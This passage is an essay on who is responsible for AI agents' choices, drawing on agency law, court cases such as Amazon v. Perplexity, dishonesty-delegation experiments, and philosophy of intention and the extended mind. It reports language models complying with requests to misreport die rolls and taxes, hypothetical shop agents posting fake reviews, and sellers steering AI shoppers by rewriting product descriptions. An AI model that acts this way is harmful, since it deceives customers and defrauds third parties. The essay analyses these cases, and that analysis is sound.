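In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an employment contract with a reward function, the score that a developer trains an AI system to maximize. In one of their examples, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. It may knock over a vase in its path, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker's contract doesn't mention them either, but the worker walks around the vase because he knows that employers dislike breakages, and that his boss, his colleagues and possibly a court would hold one against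 him. The law and shared norms supply the terms that the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need some way to learn and apply those terms.

Language models have made the first half of this problem easier, because their training data includes a great deal about ordinary objects such as vases. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models often met unstated requirements, but they did worst on those that apply only in particular situations. Avoiding the casino is a requirement of this kind, because a casino is a good venue for most charities.

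Omar avoids the casino partly because he could lose his job. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that liability can't deter AI agents, and that they can't fulfill a human agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. An AI system might still avoid the casino because of its training, but Helen would then be relying on the training alone, while an employer can also rely on an employee's fear of the consequences.

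### Formal and real authority

Helen could insist on approving every booking herself, but this might give her less control than it seems to. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain why by distinguishing *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision.

In the core of the model, Helen and Omar each investigate the possible venues. Each either learns what all the venues are like, with probability E for Helen and *e* for Omar, or learns nothing. Working harder raises the probability of learning but is more burdensome. Some venues are so bad that picking one blindly would be worse than canceling the meeting, which is worth zero. Helen's favorite venue is worth B to her and Omar's favorite is worth αB to her, where α is a number between zero and one that measures how well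 their interests agree.

If Helen is informed, she picks her favorite. If only Omar is, he proposes his favorite and she approves it, because αB is better than nothing and she has no way to find anything better. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·*e*·αB

Suppose E is 0.2, *e* is 0.8 and α is 0.7. Helen then makes the real choice 20% of the time and Omar makes it 64% of the time. In the remaining 16%, neither knows enough and there is no meeting. Her expected benefit is 0.648B. If she vetoed everything she hadn't investigated, it would be only 0.2B. She is therefore right to approve his proposals, even though he has most of the real authority. The less she knows, the more often he makes the real choice.

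Investigating more would give Helen more control, but it would also discourage Omar, since his work is wasted whenever she overrules him. With a standard cost of effort, his best choice is *e* = 1 − E. If Helen raises E to 0.5, *e* drops to 0.5 and her expected benefit rises only to 0.675B, instead of the 0.78B she would get if Omar kept working as hard as before. Aghion and Tirole use this effect to explain why a boss may hand over even the formal right to decide.

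An AI assistant doesn't usually search less thoroughly because its user might overrule it, so checking its proposals should bring more of the benefit. But people may check less when a fluent proposal arrives in ten seconds. The model also depends on Omar's favorite being worth something to Helen. She can judge that after working with him for years, but she knows much less about an AI released last month. If the AI's typical proposal could do more harm than canceling the meeting, approving it without checking would no longer make sense.

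### Agency rules for software

The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. American statutes on electronic transactions nevertheless allow programs to form binding contracts that no human has reviewed. So if Helen's AI assistant books a hall within its instructions, the charity will normally owe the money, just as it would if Omar had made the booking.

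In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt accepts that agency law and the economics of agency describe the problems with AI agents well. These agents have information their users lack, they have discretion, and their loyalty is uncertain. He is less confident about the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which may fail when systems make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and on a large scale. For example, a human supervisor can read Omar's three emails to a hotel, but not the exchanges of a thousand software agents that each negotiate with forty hotels. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure built around inclusivity, visibility and liability.

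*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that both computer science and law have good ways of thinking about incomplete instructions, but that computer scientists have neglected loyalty and the interests of third parties. Shopping agents show why loyalty is difficult. The Restatement forbids a human buyer from taking a material benefit from a seller in connection with a purchase for the principal. Allouah and colleagues found that sellers could influence AI shoppers by rewriting a product's description. The software received no benefit, so this rule wouldn't have prevented the influence.

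### The programmer's state of mind

Some legal questions depend on what a party knew, and these are harder to answer when software makes the decisions. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, left its market with very few orders. The exchange's software automatically closed some customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2, a trading firm, at about ten bitcoins per ether, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

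No human took part in the trades on either side. B2C2's software offered ether at that price because Maxime Boonen, a director who wrote the software, had set a fallback price of ten bitcoins for when market data ran short. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 couldn't take advantage of it. This argument required B2C2 to have known about the mistake, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

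In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal considered the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades occurred. It asked whether he had expected that only someone making a mistake would accept the price, and had meant to profit from the mistake. The court found that he hadn't, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought the court could ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and that such a trader would have seen an obvious error.

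Looking to Boonen made sense because he had set the price himself. If he had typed a different fallback, the software would have offered a different price, and another programmer's code with his fallback would have offered the same price as his. The majority also stressed that the program was deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output.

The approach is much less useful for Helen's AI assistant. She didn't program it, and the engineers who did have never heard of her charity. A court couldn't learn why the assistant chose the room above the casino by examining the engineers' state of mind when they trained the model. It could still answer Mance's question, which doesn't require anyone to have known about the choice in advance.

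### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon had already told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but the order was on hold during the appeal.

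The case depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address automatically, and said the software has no intent apart from what the user directs it to do. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, one judge suggested the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", and another asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

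On August 4, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) concluded for the court that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. The federal law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission. Smith read "whoever" to mean a person, and held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by sending the Assistant instructions. Smith also noted that courts must read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly, and that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers liable for helping Perplexity.

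This concerns only entry to the store, though it sounds like a judicial statement of the capability view. If a shopper asks for toothpaste from Amazon, any working agent has to go to Amazon, and if she names another shop, it will go there instead, so her objective determines which store the agent enters. Her objective may not determine the brand of toothpaste, and the court didn't say who chooses that. The court also didn't discuss a shopper who doesn't name a shop, in which case going to Amazon would be a choice she hadn't specified.

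Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, and that this would damage customers' goodwill. Smith thought the harm was abstract, partly because it was unclear how much users would blame the Assistant when they had chosen to use it.

The ruling is narrow. It doesn't create a general law of AI agents, and it doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways or whether different facts might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant enough to count as gaining entry itself. Yona (2026) reports that on August 18 Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

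Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message saying that unauthorized agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Smith had noted that the ruling left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms with customers. For now, a shopper who uses software to shop on Amazon counts as the one accessing the store, and Amazon can try to hold her to its terms.

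### What the precedent supports

Agency law gives the capability view considerable support. An old legal maxim holds that whoever acts through another acts herself. The charity owes $900 for the hall Omar picked, even though Helen had never heard of that hall, and it would have owed the same if another assistant had picked the other $900 hall. Courts have applied such rules for centuries without releasing a principal from a contract merely because her agent used some judgment.

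But the same fact shows that being bound by a choice is different from having made it. Helen is bound whichever hall Omar picks, so her obligation can't be evidence that she picked it. She may even owe money for a hotel she had forbidden. The rest of agency law also depends on the choices being Omar's. He has to be loyal because he could choose badly for her, and she wouldn't need to ratify an unauthorized booking if it were already her own act. The charity's liability to the cyclist is called *vicarious* because someone else committed the wrong.

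The law can bind Helen to Omar's choices and still treat them as his because Omar is a person. If a program makes the booking, the courts call it a tool, and there is no second person between Helen and the hotel. This becomes a problem when the program makes choices of its own, because Helen may owe the hotel $3,000 and have no assistant from whom to recover the loss. She could seek the money from the developer, but *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. Each of them can argue that the choice came from one of the others.

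## Experiments on cheating through AI, and the difference between intending and foreseeing

The user has more to gain than anyone else from disowning an AI agent's choice, because an agent given a goal like "increase profit" can benefit the user through a choice the user never had to state. Behavioral scientists have tested how readily people take advantage of this.

### Ten die rolls

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people one cent for every point they reported on ten rolls of a die. Every participant saw the same rolls: 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Earlier research found that behavior in this task predicts real dishonesty, such as dodging fares on public transportation.

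The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it under one of three kinds of instruction:

| Who reports | What the participant does | People | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enters each roll | 152 | 95% |
| A machine with explicit rules | States what to report for each of the six possible rolls | 142 | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picks one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | 150 | about 50% |
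| A machine with a goal | Sets a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, participants in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did so under each kind of instruction, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

The figure for the dial needs some care because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. Figures in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* show that the choices weren't random, since more than a quarter of people turned the dial all the way to profit, compared with the one in seven expected by chance. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reports instead of counting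 honest people.

A quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules also cheated, so vague wording can't be the whole explanation. To cheat, they had to spell out a lie such as "if the roll is 1, report 6", yet they did so far more often than people who entered the reports themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected. People seem to find it easier to lie through a machine, especially when they don't have to state the lie.

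### A vague goal with only one answer

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid dishonesty partly because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. A person who gives an AI the goal "maximize profit" can get the money without putting the lie into words.

The goal was more specific than it sounds, though. The participant couldn't change the rolls, so the only way to raise profit was to misreport them, and only ten sixes would earn the full 60 cents. Any search that met the objective would therefore have reported ten sixes. Setting the dial to accuracy would have produced honest reports, so the cheating followed from what the participant chose.

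At the middle settings, the program adjusted reports at random until they reached a total that depended on the dial. If the dial called for 45, the program had to add ten points. The participant therefore controlled how much cheating there was, and the program determined only which rolls were misreported.

Most real profit goals can be met honestly. The Max Planck Institute describes a ride-sharing app whose algorithm encouraged drivers to relocate in order to create a shortage and raise prices. Probably nobody told the algorithm to do this, and the company could have made money in other ways. The company profited from a method that its objective hadn't specified.

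A person can also get a dishonest result by choosing a search that tends to produce one. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose between agents after seeing their past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Someone who picks a search for its inductive bias can't reasonably call the results of that bias accidental.

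People did this before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment on giving money away, in which people tended to pick human representatives who would donate the least. But delegation doesn't always make people behave worse, since the paper's own result was that artificial agents made people more generous when a group faced a shared risk.

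### Asking a person or a language model to cheat

In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and people asked models to cheat about as often as they asked humans. Some instructions only hinted at cheating. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the AI to do what it thought was right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

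Another 975 people acted as the human agents. They earned a bonus for reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Humans and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, humans complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%.

A fourth study used a tax return instead of a die. The 695 people giving instructions first earned money by sorting numbers, then had an agent declare their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. The 869 human agents complied with 26% of the requests to declare nothing, compared with 61% for GPT-4. Here people did ask machines to cheat slightly more, wanting them to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

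The researchers also tried adding warnings to the die-roll instructions. With no warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. A general reminder about fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's usual response, but not those of the other three. The most effective warning was an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, where a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to put it. All four models are now old, so rates for current models may be quite different.

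A human who receives an instruction can object, and more than half of these agents did. Those who complied made their own choice and share the blame. A model that complies 98% of the time adds very little of its own to the request, so the capability view applies to an explicit request for cheating about as well as it applies to using a calculator.

### Means and side effects

Hints and profit goals are harder to judge. Suppose Ruth and Paul each own an online shop, and each tells an AI agent to raise this month's profit. Both agents post fake customer reviews, and sales go up. Ruth had read that her agent sometimes did this and thought it fairly likely to happen. Paul's agent had worked honestly for a year, and its maker said it couldn't post reviews, but an unannounced overnight update made it able to.

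Both owners profited from a choice that neither stated. To tell them apart, philosophers would ask what each owner *intended*, either as a goal or as a means, and what each merely *foresaw*. The best-known principle that relies on this distinction is the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defense. According to the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong.

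The usual example is a pair of bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, and the other attacks a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die. Only the second can appeal to the doctrine, which traditionally has four conditions:

1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
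4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The doctrine wouldn't excuse Ruth even if she wanted only the profit and merely foresaw the fake reviews. The extra profit came from customers who believed the reviews, so she fails the third condition. She also fails the fourth, because a month's profit is a poor reason to deceive people. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to minimize the harm they foresee, which Ruth could have done by typing "no fake reviews". Paul doesn't need the doctrine's excuse, because he foresaw no harm.

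It is less clear whether Ruth meets the second condition, because the doctrine assumes that a person picks her own means, and Ruth left that choice to a search.

### Filling in a partial plan

Michael Bratman's account of intention is useful here because it describes what intentions do. In *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984), he rejects the idea that an intention is just a desire plus a belief. He sees people as "planning creatures" who settle on something in advance and work out the details later. Bratman (1987) develops this into a theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans. A person who intends something normally works out how to bring it about, rules out other plans that conflict with it, and tries again if the first attempt fails.

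This separates the two bombers. The one attacking morale won't order a troop movement that would make the enemy evacuate the civilians, because the evacuation would spoil his plan. The one attacking a military target has no such reason to avoid ordering one.

Ruth doesn't do any of these things for the reviews. She doesn't write them or arrange her other plans around them, and if the site deletes them, the agent posts new ones while she sleeps. Her plan stopped at "raise profit". Normally she would have worked out the rest herself, forming further intentions as she went, but the search filled it in for her. On Bratman's account she intends the profit and not the reviews, which is good support for the gap-filling view. That could change if she got more involved. For example, if she put off installing a planned filter against invented reviews because sales were good, she would be protecting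 the reviews as part of her plan.

### How close is too close

Even when people choose their own means, it can be hard to say exactly what they intend. The first bomber could claim that he only needed the civilians to *look* dead until the enemy surrendered. In *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, Delaney describes the general worry that what looks like an intended harm may really be a neutral effect that the person intended, very close to a harm they only foresaw. A participant who turned the dial to profit could claim to have intended only the number 60, and Ruth could say she wanted customers to feel confident, not to believe anything false. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*, and they have no agreed solution.

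According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn proposes asking whether a person deliberately involves the victims in something that serves her purpose. Posting fake reviews involves customers in this way, so someone who posts them herself meets Quinn's test however she describes the effect she wanted. The question for Ruth is whether giving the job to an agent that she suspects of posting fake reviews also counts as deliberately involving the customers.

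One way to judge closeness is to look at which results would meet the goal. At the top setting of the dial, all of them contain false reports, so nobody who understands the task can aim at the result and treat the lying as something separate. A shop has many honest ways to raise profit, such as cheaper packaging, so the reviews are further from what Ruth asked for. If she had demanded a tenfold increase by Friday, she would have left far fewer honest options, and her claim that she hadn't meant the reviews would be weaker.

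### Purpose and knowledge in criminal law

Criminal law draws a similar line, but often gives it less weight. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, grades four states of mind. A person causes a result *purposely* if it is her conscious aim and *knowingly* if she is aware that it is practically certain. She causes it *recklessly* if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and *negligently* if she should have been aware of such a risk.

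For many serious crimes, including murder, the Code accepts either purpose or knowledge, so it is no defense to murder that the death was only a foreseen side effect. Purpose matters more in a few areas. For example, someone who helps another person commit a crime is generally guilty as an accomplice only if she means to promote or assist it.

If these grades applied to die rolls, a participant who understood the task and turned the dial all the way to profit would have misreported at least knowingly. Ruth thought the reviews were likely but not certain, which suggests recklessness. Once the reviews are online, she can't protect herself by leaving the agent running and refusing to open its log, because under the Code a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes it isn't. Paul isn't even negligent, because a reasonable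 owner in his position wouldn't have noticed the risk.

### The chairman and the environment

Ordinary judgments don't follow these definitions. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, the chairman of a company hears that a new program will raise profits and harm the environment. He answers that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants the profit. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the program *helps* the environment.

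Of those who read the first story, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% of the others said he had helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, with 42 people, a lieutenant ordered soldiers either into or out of the enemy's line of fire without caring what happened to them. Of those who read that he sent the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, while 30% of the others said he had intentionally taken them out of it. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, blame for the harm averaged 4.8 and praise for the help averaged 1.4.

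The result also holds in a large sample. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even wider gap, with 90.5% calling the harm intentional and 7.5% calling the help intentional. The gap was wider among managers than among other respondents. Judgments about intention did not fully explain the difference between blame and praise. On a scale from 1 to 6, people who thought the harm was unintentional still gave the chairman 3.7 for blame, while those who thought the help was unintentional gave him 2.3 for praise.

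Philosophers disagree about why this happens. Calling an act intentional may be partly a moral judgment, or people may infer more about the chairman's attitude than the story states. Either explanation makes intention a less reliable test of whether Ruth did wrong, because people may call the reviews intentional only after deciding that she did wrong.

If Ruth's agent had instead raised profit by adding a missing allergy warning to a product page, few people would say that she intentionally protected customers with allergies, although she typed the same words and left the method to the same search. People will probably talk like supporters of the capability view when an AI does harm and like supporters of the gap-filling view when it does good. But the chairman knew exactly what would happen, while Ruth only suspected it, so fewer people might call her fake reviews intentional.

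As Danaher and his colleagues argued, AI users also deserve blame for bad output more readily than credit for good output. In the experiment by Earp and colleagues, personalizing the model mainly affected credit. Credit seems to depend a lot on how much the person contributed to the search, while blame depends more on the objective she set and the risks she accepted. A user who hands over the whole search therefore loses much of the credit for good output but still deserves most of the blame for bad output.

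### The responsibility gap

Paul deserves no blame, but his customers were still deceived. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines would make such cases more common. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its instructions what to expect, so she can control it and accepts responsibility when she switches it on. Similarly, someone who burns down her house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

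Learning machines upset this arrangement because they change their own rules while in use. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted that wait. Better engineering wouldn't remove all such errors, because the system learns by trial and error and has to make some mistakes.

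People can be responsible for taking a risk without being able to predict exactly how it will turn out. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling adaptive elevators without a proper warning, but he thinks that knowing how often they fail doesn't establish who is responsible for a particular failure. His argument requires too much foresight. Ruth is to blame for letting the agent post the reviews, even though she couldn't have predicted the wording of a single one. The responsibility gap is real for Paul, who had no reason to suspect anything, but not for everyone whose machine does something unpredictable.

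Nearly two decades later, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the problem still had no accepted solution, and that people had since brought much more unpredictable AI into their lives.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) reply that good design can prevent such gaps. They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for such control.

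The first is *tracking*, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on its photos, but it was tracking the wrong thing and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing for tracking is like changing the objective to see whether the result changes too, except that it also covers reasons that nobody typed. Paul's dislike of fraud was one of his reasons, and his agent didn't respond to it.

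The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able both to understand what it can do and to see that others may hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, and there is a responsibility gap even though everyone meant well.

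Control in this sense doesn't require watching every step. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink, and someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the outcome. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war to gain an advantage meets both conditions, since the weapon does what she wants and she is culpable for the attack.

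Ruth's position is like that commander's. The agent served her reasons for acting, and she knew what it might do. Ignoring the log wouldn't excuse her, because she was in a position to understand, and that is enough. In Paul's case, the company that updated the agent may be responsible. But if its engineers assumed that shop owners would check for fake reviews, and the owners relied on the company's assurance, his customers face a responsibility gap.

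The account is less definite about *whose* reasons a system has to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant, and accept that people will disagree about which are relevant. A language model that refuses to misreport die rolls is following its developer's reasons instead of the user's. It can still be under human control, but the user has less of it. So a system can meet both conditions without being controlled by the person who set its goal.

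Köbis and colleagues recommend against interfaces that let people easily claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. The dial could have carried a warning that its top setting would turn eight of a participant's ten rolls into false sixes. Anyone who chose that setting after reading the warning would have endorsed the lies as well as the profit.

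## Otto's notebook and AI as part of the user's mind

In the arguments about Ruth and Paul, the agent counts as something outside its owner. If an AI assistant were part of its user's mind, as her memory is, its search would be her own by definition, and the assistant would make no choices apart from hers.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, gave philosophers a reason to take this possibility seriously. They argued that a mind can include objects outside the body. (A footnote says that they listed themselves in order of how strongly they believed it.)

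### A video game and a museum

Clark and Chalmers's first example is Tetris, a game in which the player rotates falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Imagining a shape rotated by 90 degrees takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers ask the reader to imagine a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer does. The implant's work would surely count as part of the player's thinking, and they see no reason to treat the button differently merely because it is outside the skull.

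The second example extends the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed it too, because the information was in his notebook, ready for use. If Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, every explanation of what he does would need an extra step about the notebook. Nobody adds such a step for Inga by mentioning her beliefs about her memory.

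They list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts on anything it covers without consulting it.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure about the fourth, since people might also acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memory.

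### Three tools and four conditions

Suppose Nadia always carries a calculator, often uses a web search engine, and has an AI assistant that keeps notes on what she tells it.

| Condition | Calculator | Search engine | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly available | Yes | Usually | Usually, until the company changes it |
| Easily accessed | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it may fail to find its own notes |
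| Automatically trusted | Yes | Sometimes | Often, and sometimes unwisely |
| Endorsed earlier | The rules, but not each answer | Rarely | What she told it, but not what it newly writes |

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would fail several of the conditions for most people. Phones have since made the Internet much easier to reach. New Scientist reports that Clark now worries about people becoming vulnerable if online services such as generative AI are cut off, for instance by a power failure. Otto could lose his notebook too, but a company can also replace Nadia's assistant overnight with one that works differently, which nobody can do with Otto's notebook.

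Access is harder to judge when software selects which notes to look up. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes Digital Andy, a language model connected to about 980,000 words of Clark's writing. When someone asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt. Digital Andy could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the text was divided into paragraphs. When the same text was divided into longer sections, the search missed the relevant passage, so the model couldn't tell that Clark had a cat. An assistant that looks up its notes this way could fail to retrieve something Nadia told it because of how an engineer divided the text, whereas Otto can at least leaf through his notebook.

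The third condition requires automatic trust, which has the odd result that the more carefully Nadia checks her assistant, the less it qualifies as part of her mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that accepting AI output automatically is the main way that teams of people and AI go wrong, so a language model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". Automatic trust is also a poor guide to whether someone endorses a plan, since the parent who ordered the groceries trusted the dinner plan completely without reading it.

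The fourth condition is the hardest for an AI assistant to meet. If Nadia told the assistant last year that her daughter is allergic to walnuts, its record of that is like an entry in Otto's notebook. But she can't have endorsed a paragraph that the assistant wrote a second ago.

The calculator can also give her an answer she may never have seen, such as the answer to 17 × 24, but she accepted the rules of multiplication at school, and they allow only one answer. Even if she has also accepted her assistant's way of writing, that doesn't tell her which speech she will get when she asks for a birthday speech, because the request allows millions of answers. She can endorse the speech after reading it, but she could do the same with a speech by a friend.

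A defender of the capability view might drop the fourth condition, since Clark and Chalmers have doubts about it. But suppose Otto's notebook could write its own entries, and one morning it contained a promise to sell his apartment. Otto always has the notebook, reads it easily and trusts it automatically, so the entry meets the first three conditions. Only the fourth condition distinguishes it from a promise he made himself.

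### Objections to the extended mind

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* by asking why a pencil thought that two and two make four, and they attribute to Clark the answer "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They think he mistakes being causally connected to a mind for being part of it. A pencil and coffee both help a mathematician think, but neither does any thinking. Piredda (2017) defends the extended mind in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* and says that Adams and Aizawa accept that extended minds are logically possible but deny that any exist.

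The usual reply is that the brain, pencil and paper together form a system that thinks that two and two make four. The pencil doesn't think this on its own, but neither does any single brain cell. Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why the brain, pencil and paper form one thinker when the mathematician and her coffee do not, and the four conditions are an attempt to do so.

Unlike a pencil, a language model can draft an argument or find a mistake in one, which weakens the objection that nothing like thinking happens inside the tool. But the same abilities make it easier to see the model as a second thinker. If it can write Nadia's speech by itself, that is a reason to count its work as thinking, but hardly as hers.

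Robert Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, also disputes the idea that a person's surroundings can literally be parts of her mental states. The alternative is *embedded cognition*, which Wilson (2013) describes as the view that things outside the head can deeply influence thinking, but the thinking itself takes place in the head. Michael Wheeler illustrates the difference with a jigsaw puzzle. On the embedded view, moving the pieces helps a person think, while on the extended view the pieces are among the physical things that make up her thinking, as her brain cells are.

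The embedded view can explain why Otto gets to the museum without treating the notebook as part of his mind. Its defenders can also point out that Otto has to look at a page, while Inga simply remembers. Clark and Chalmers call such differences shallow, since the robot in the *Terminator* films sees its memories as text across its field of vision, and they are still memories. Their main argument for including the notebook is that leaving it out makes explanations needlessly complicated. This is reasonable for Otto, who uses the notebook for nearly everything, but weaker for someone who asks an AI about dinner twice a week.

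Some practical questions don't depend on whether an AI is part of its user's mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI system only supports a person's reasoning from outside, anyone who systematically disrupts that support needs a justification proportionate to the harm.

The extended view wouldn't settle who made a choice, either. Clark and Chalmers think other people can hold some of a person's beliefs, and suggest that the waiter at her favorite restaurant might hold her beliefs about her favorite meals. Suppose the waiter knows that Nadia always has the sole, but brings her the cod because the kitchen has too much of it. He may be part of her extended mind when it comes to her tastes, but the cod is still his choice. So even if an AI assistant is part of its user's mind, it doesn't follow that all its choices are the user's.

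### Extenders and agents

In *AI Extenders*, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold (2019) try to distinguish uses of AI that extend a person from uses that replace her. They define a *cognitive extender* as something outside the body that is coupled to a person and improves her thinking, such that she loses all of the benefit, or more, when it is removed. She can lose more than the benefit if her own skills have declined from disuse, which leaves her worse off than if she had never had the extender.

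Someone who gives a whole novel to a translation program and collects the result has outsourced the job. But someone who knows a little of the language can leave the easy sentences to the program, work on the hard ones herself, and correct any that make no sense. She may produce a better translation than she or the program could alone, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold count the program as an extender in this second case. They write A[E] for a person A extended by a tool E, and A + E for two parties working together. They think what A[E] creates should belong to A alone.

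This helps the capability view with the translator but not with Ruth, because Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider the tool's lack of autonomy "crucial". An agent that runs a shop while its owner sleeps is closer to the program that translates the whole novel. The idea of the extended mind is therefore least useful for autonomous systems, which raise the most serious questions about whose choice a result was.

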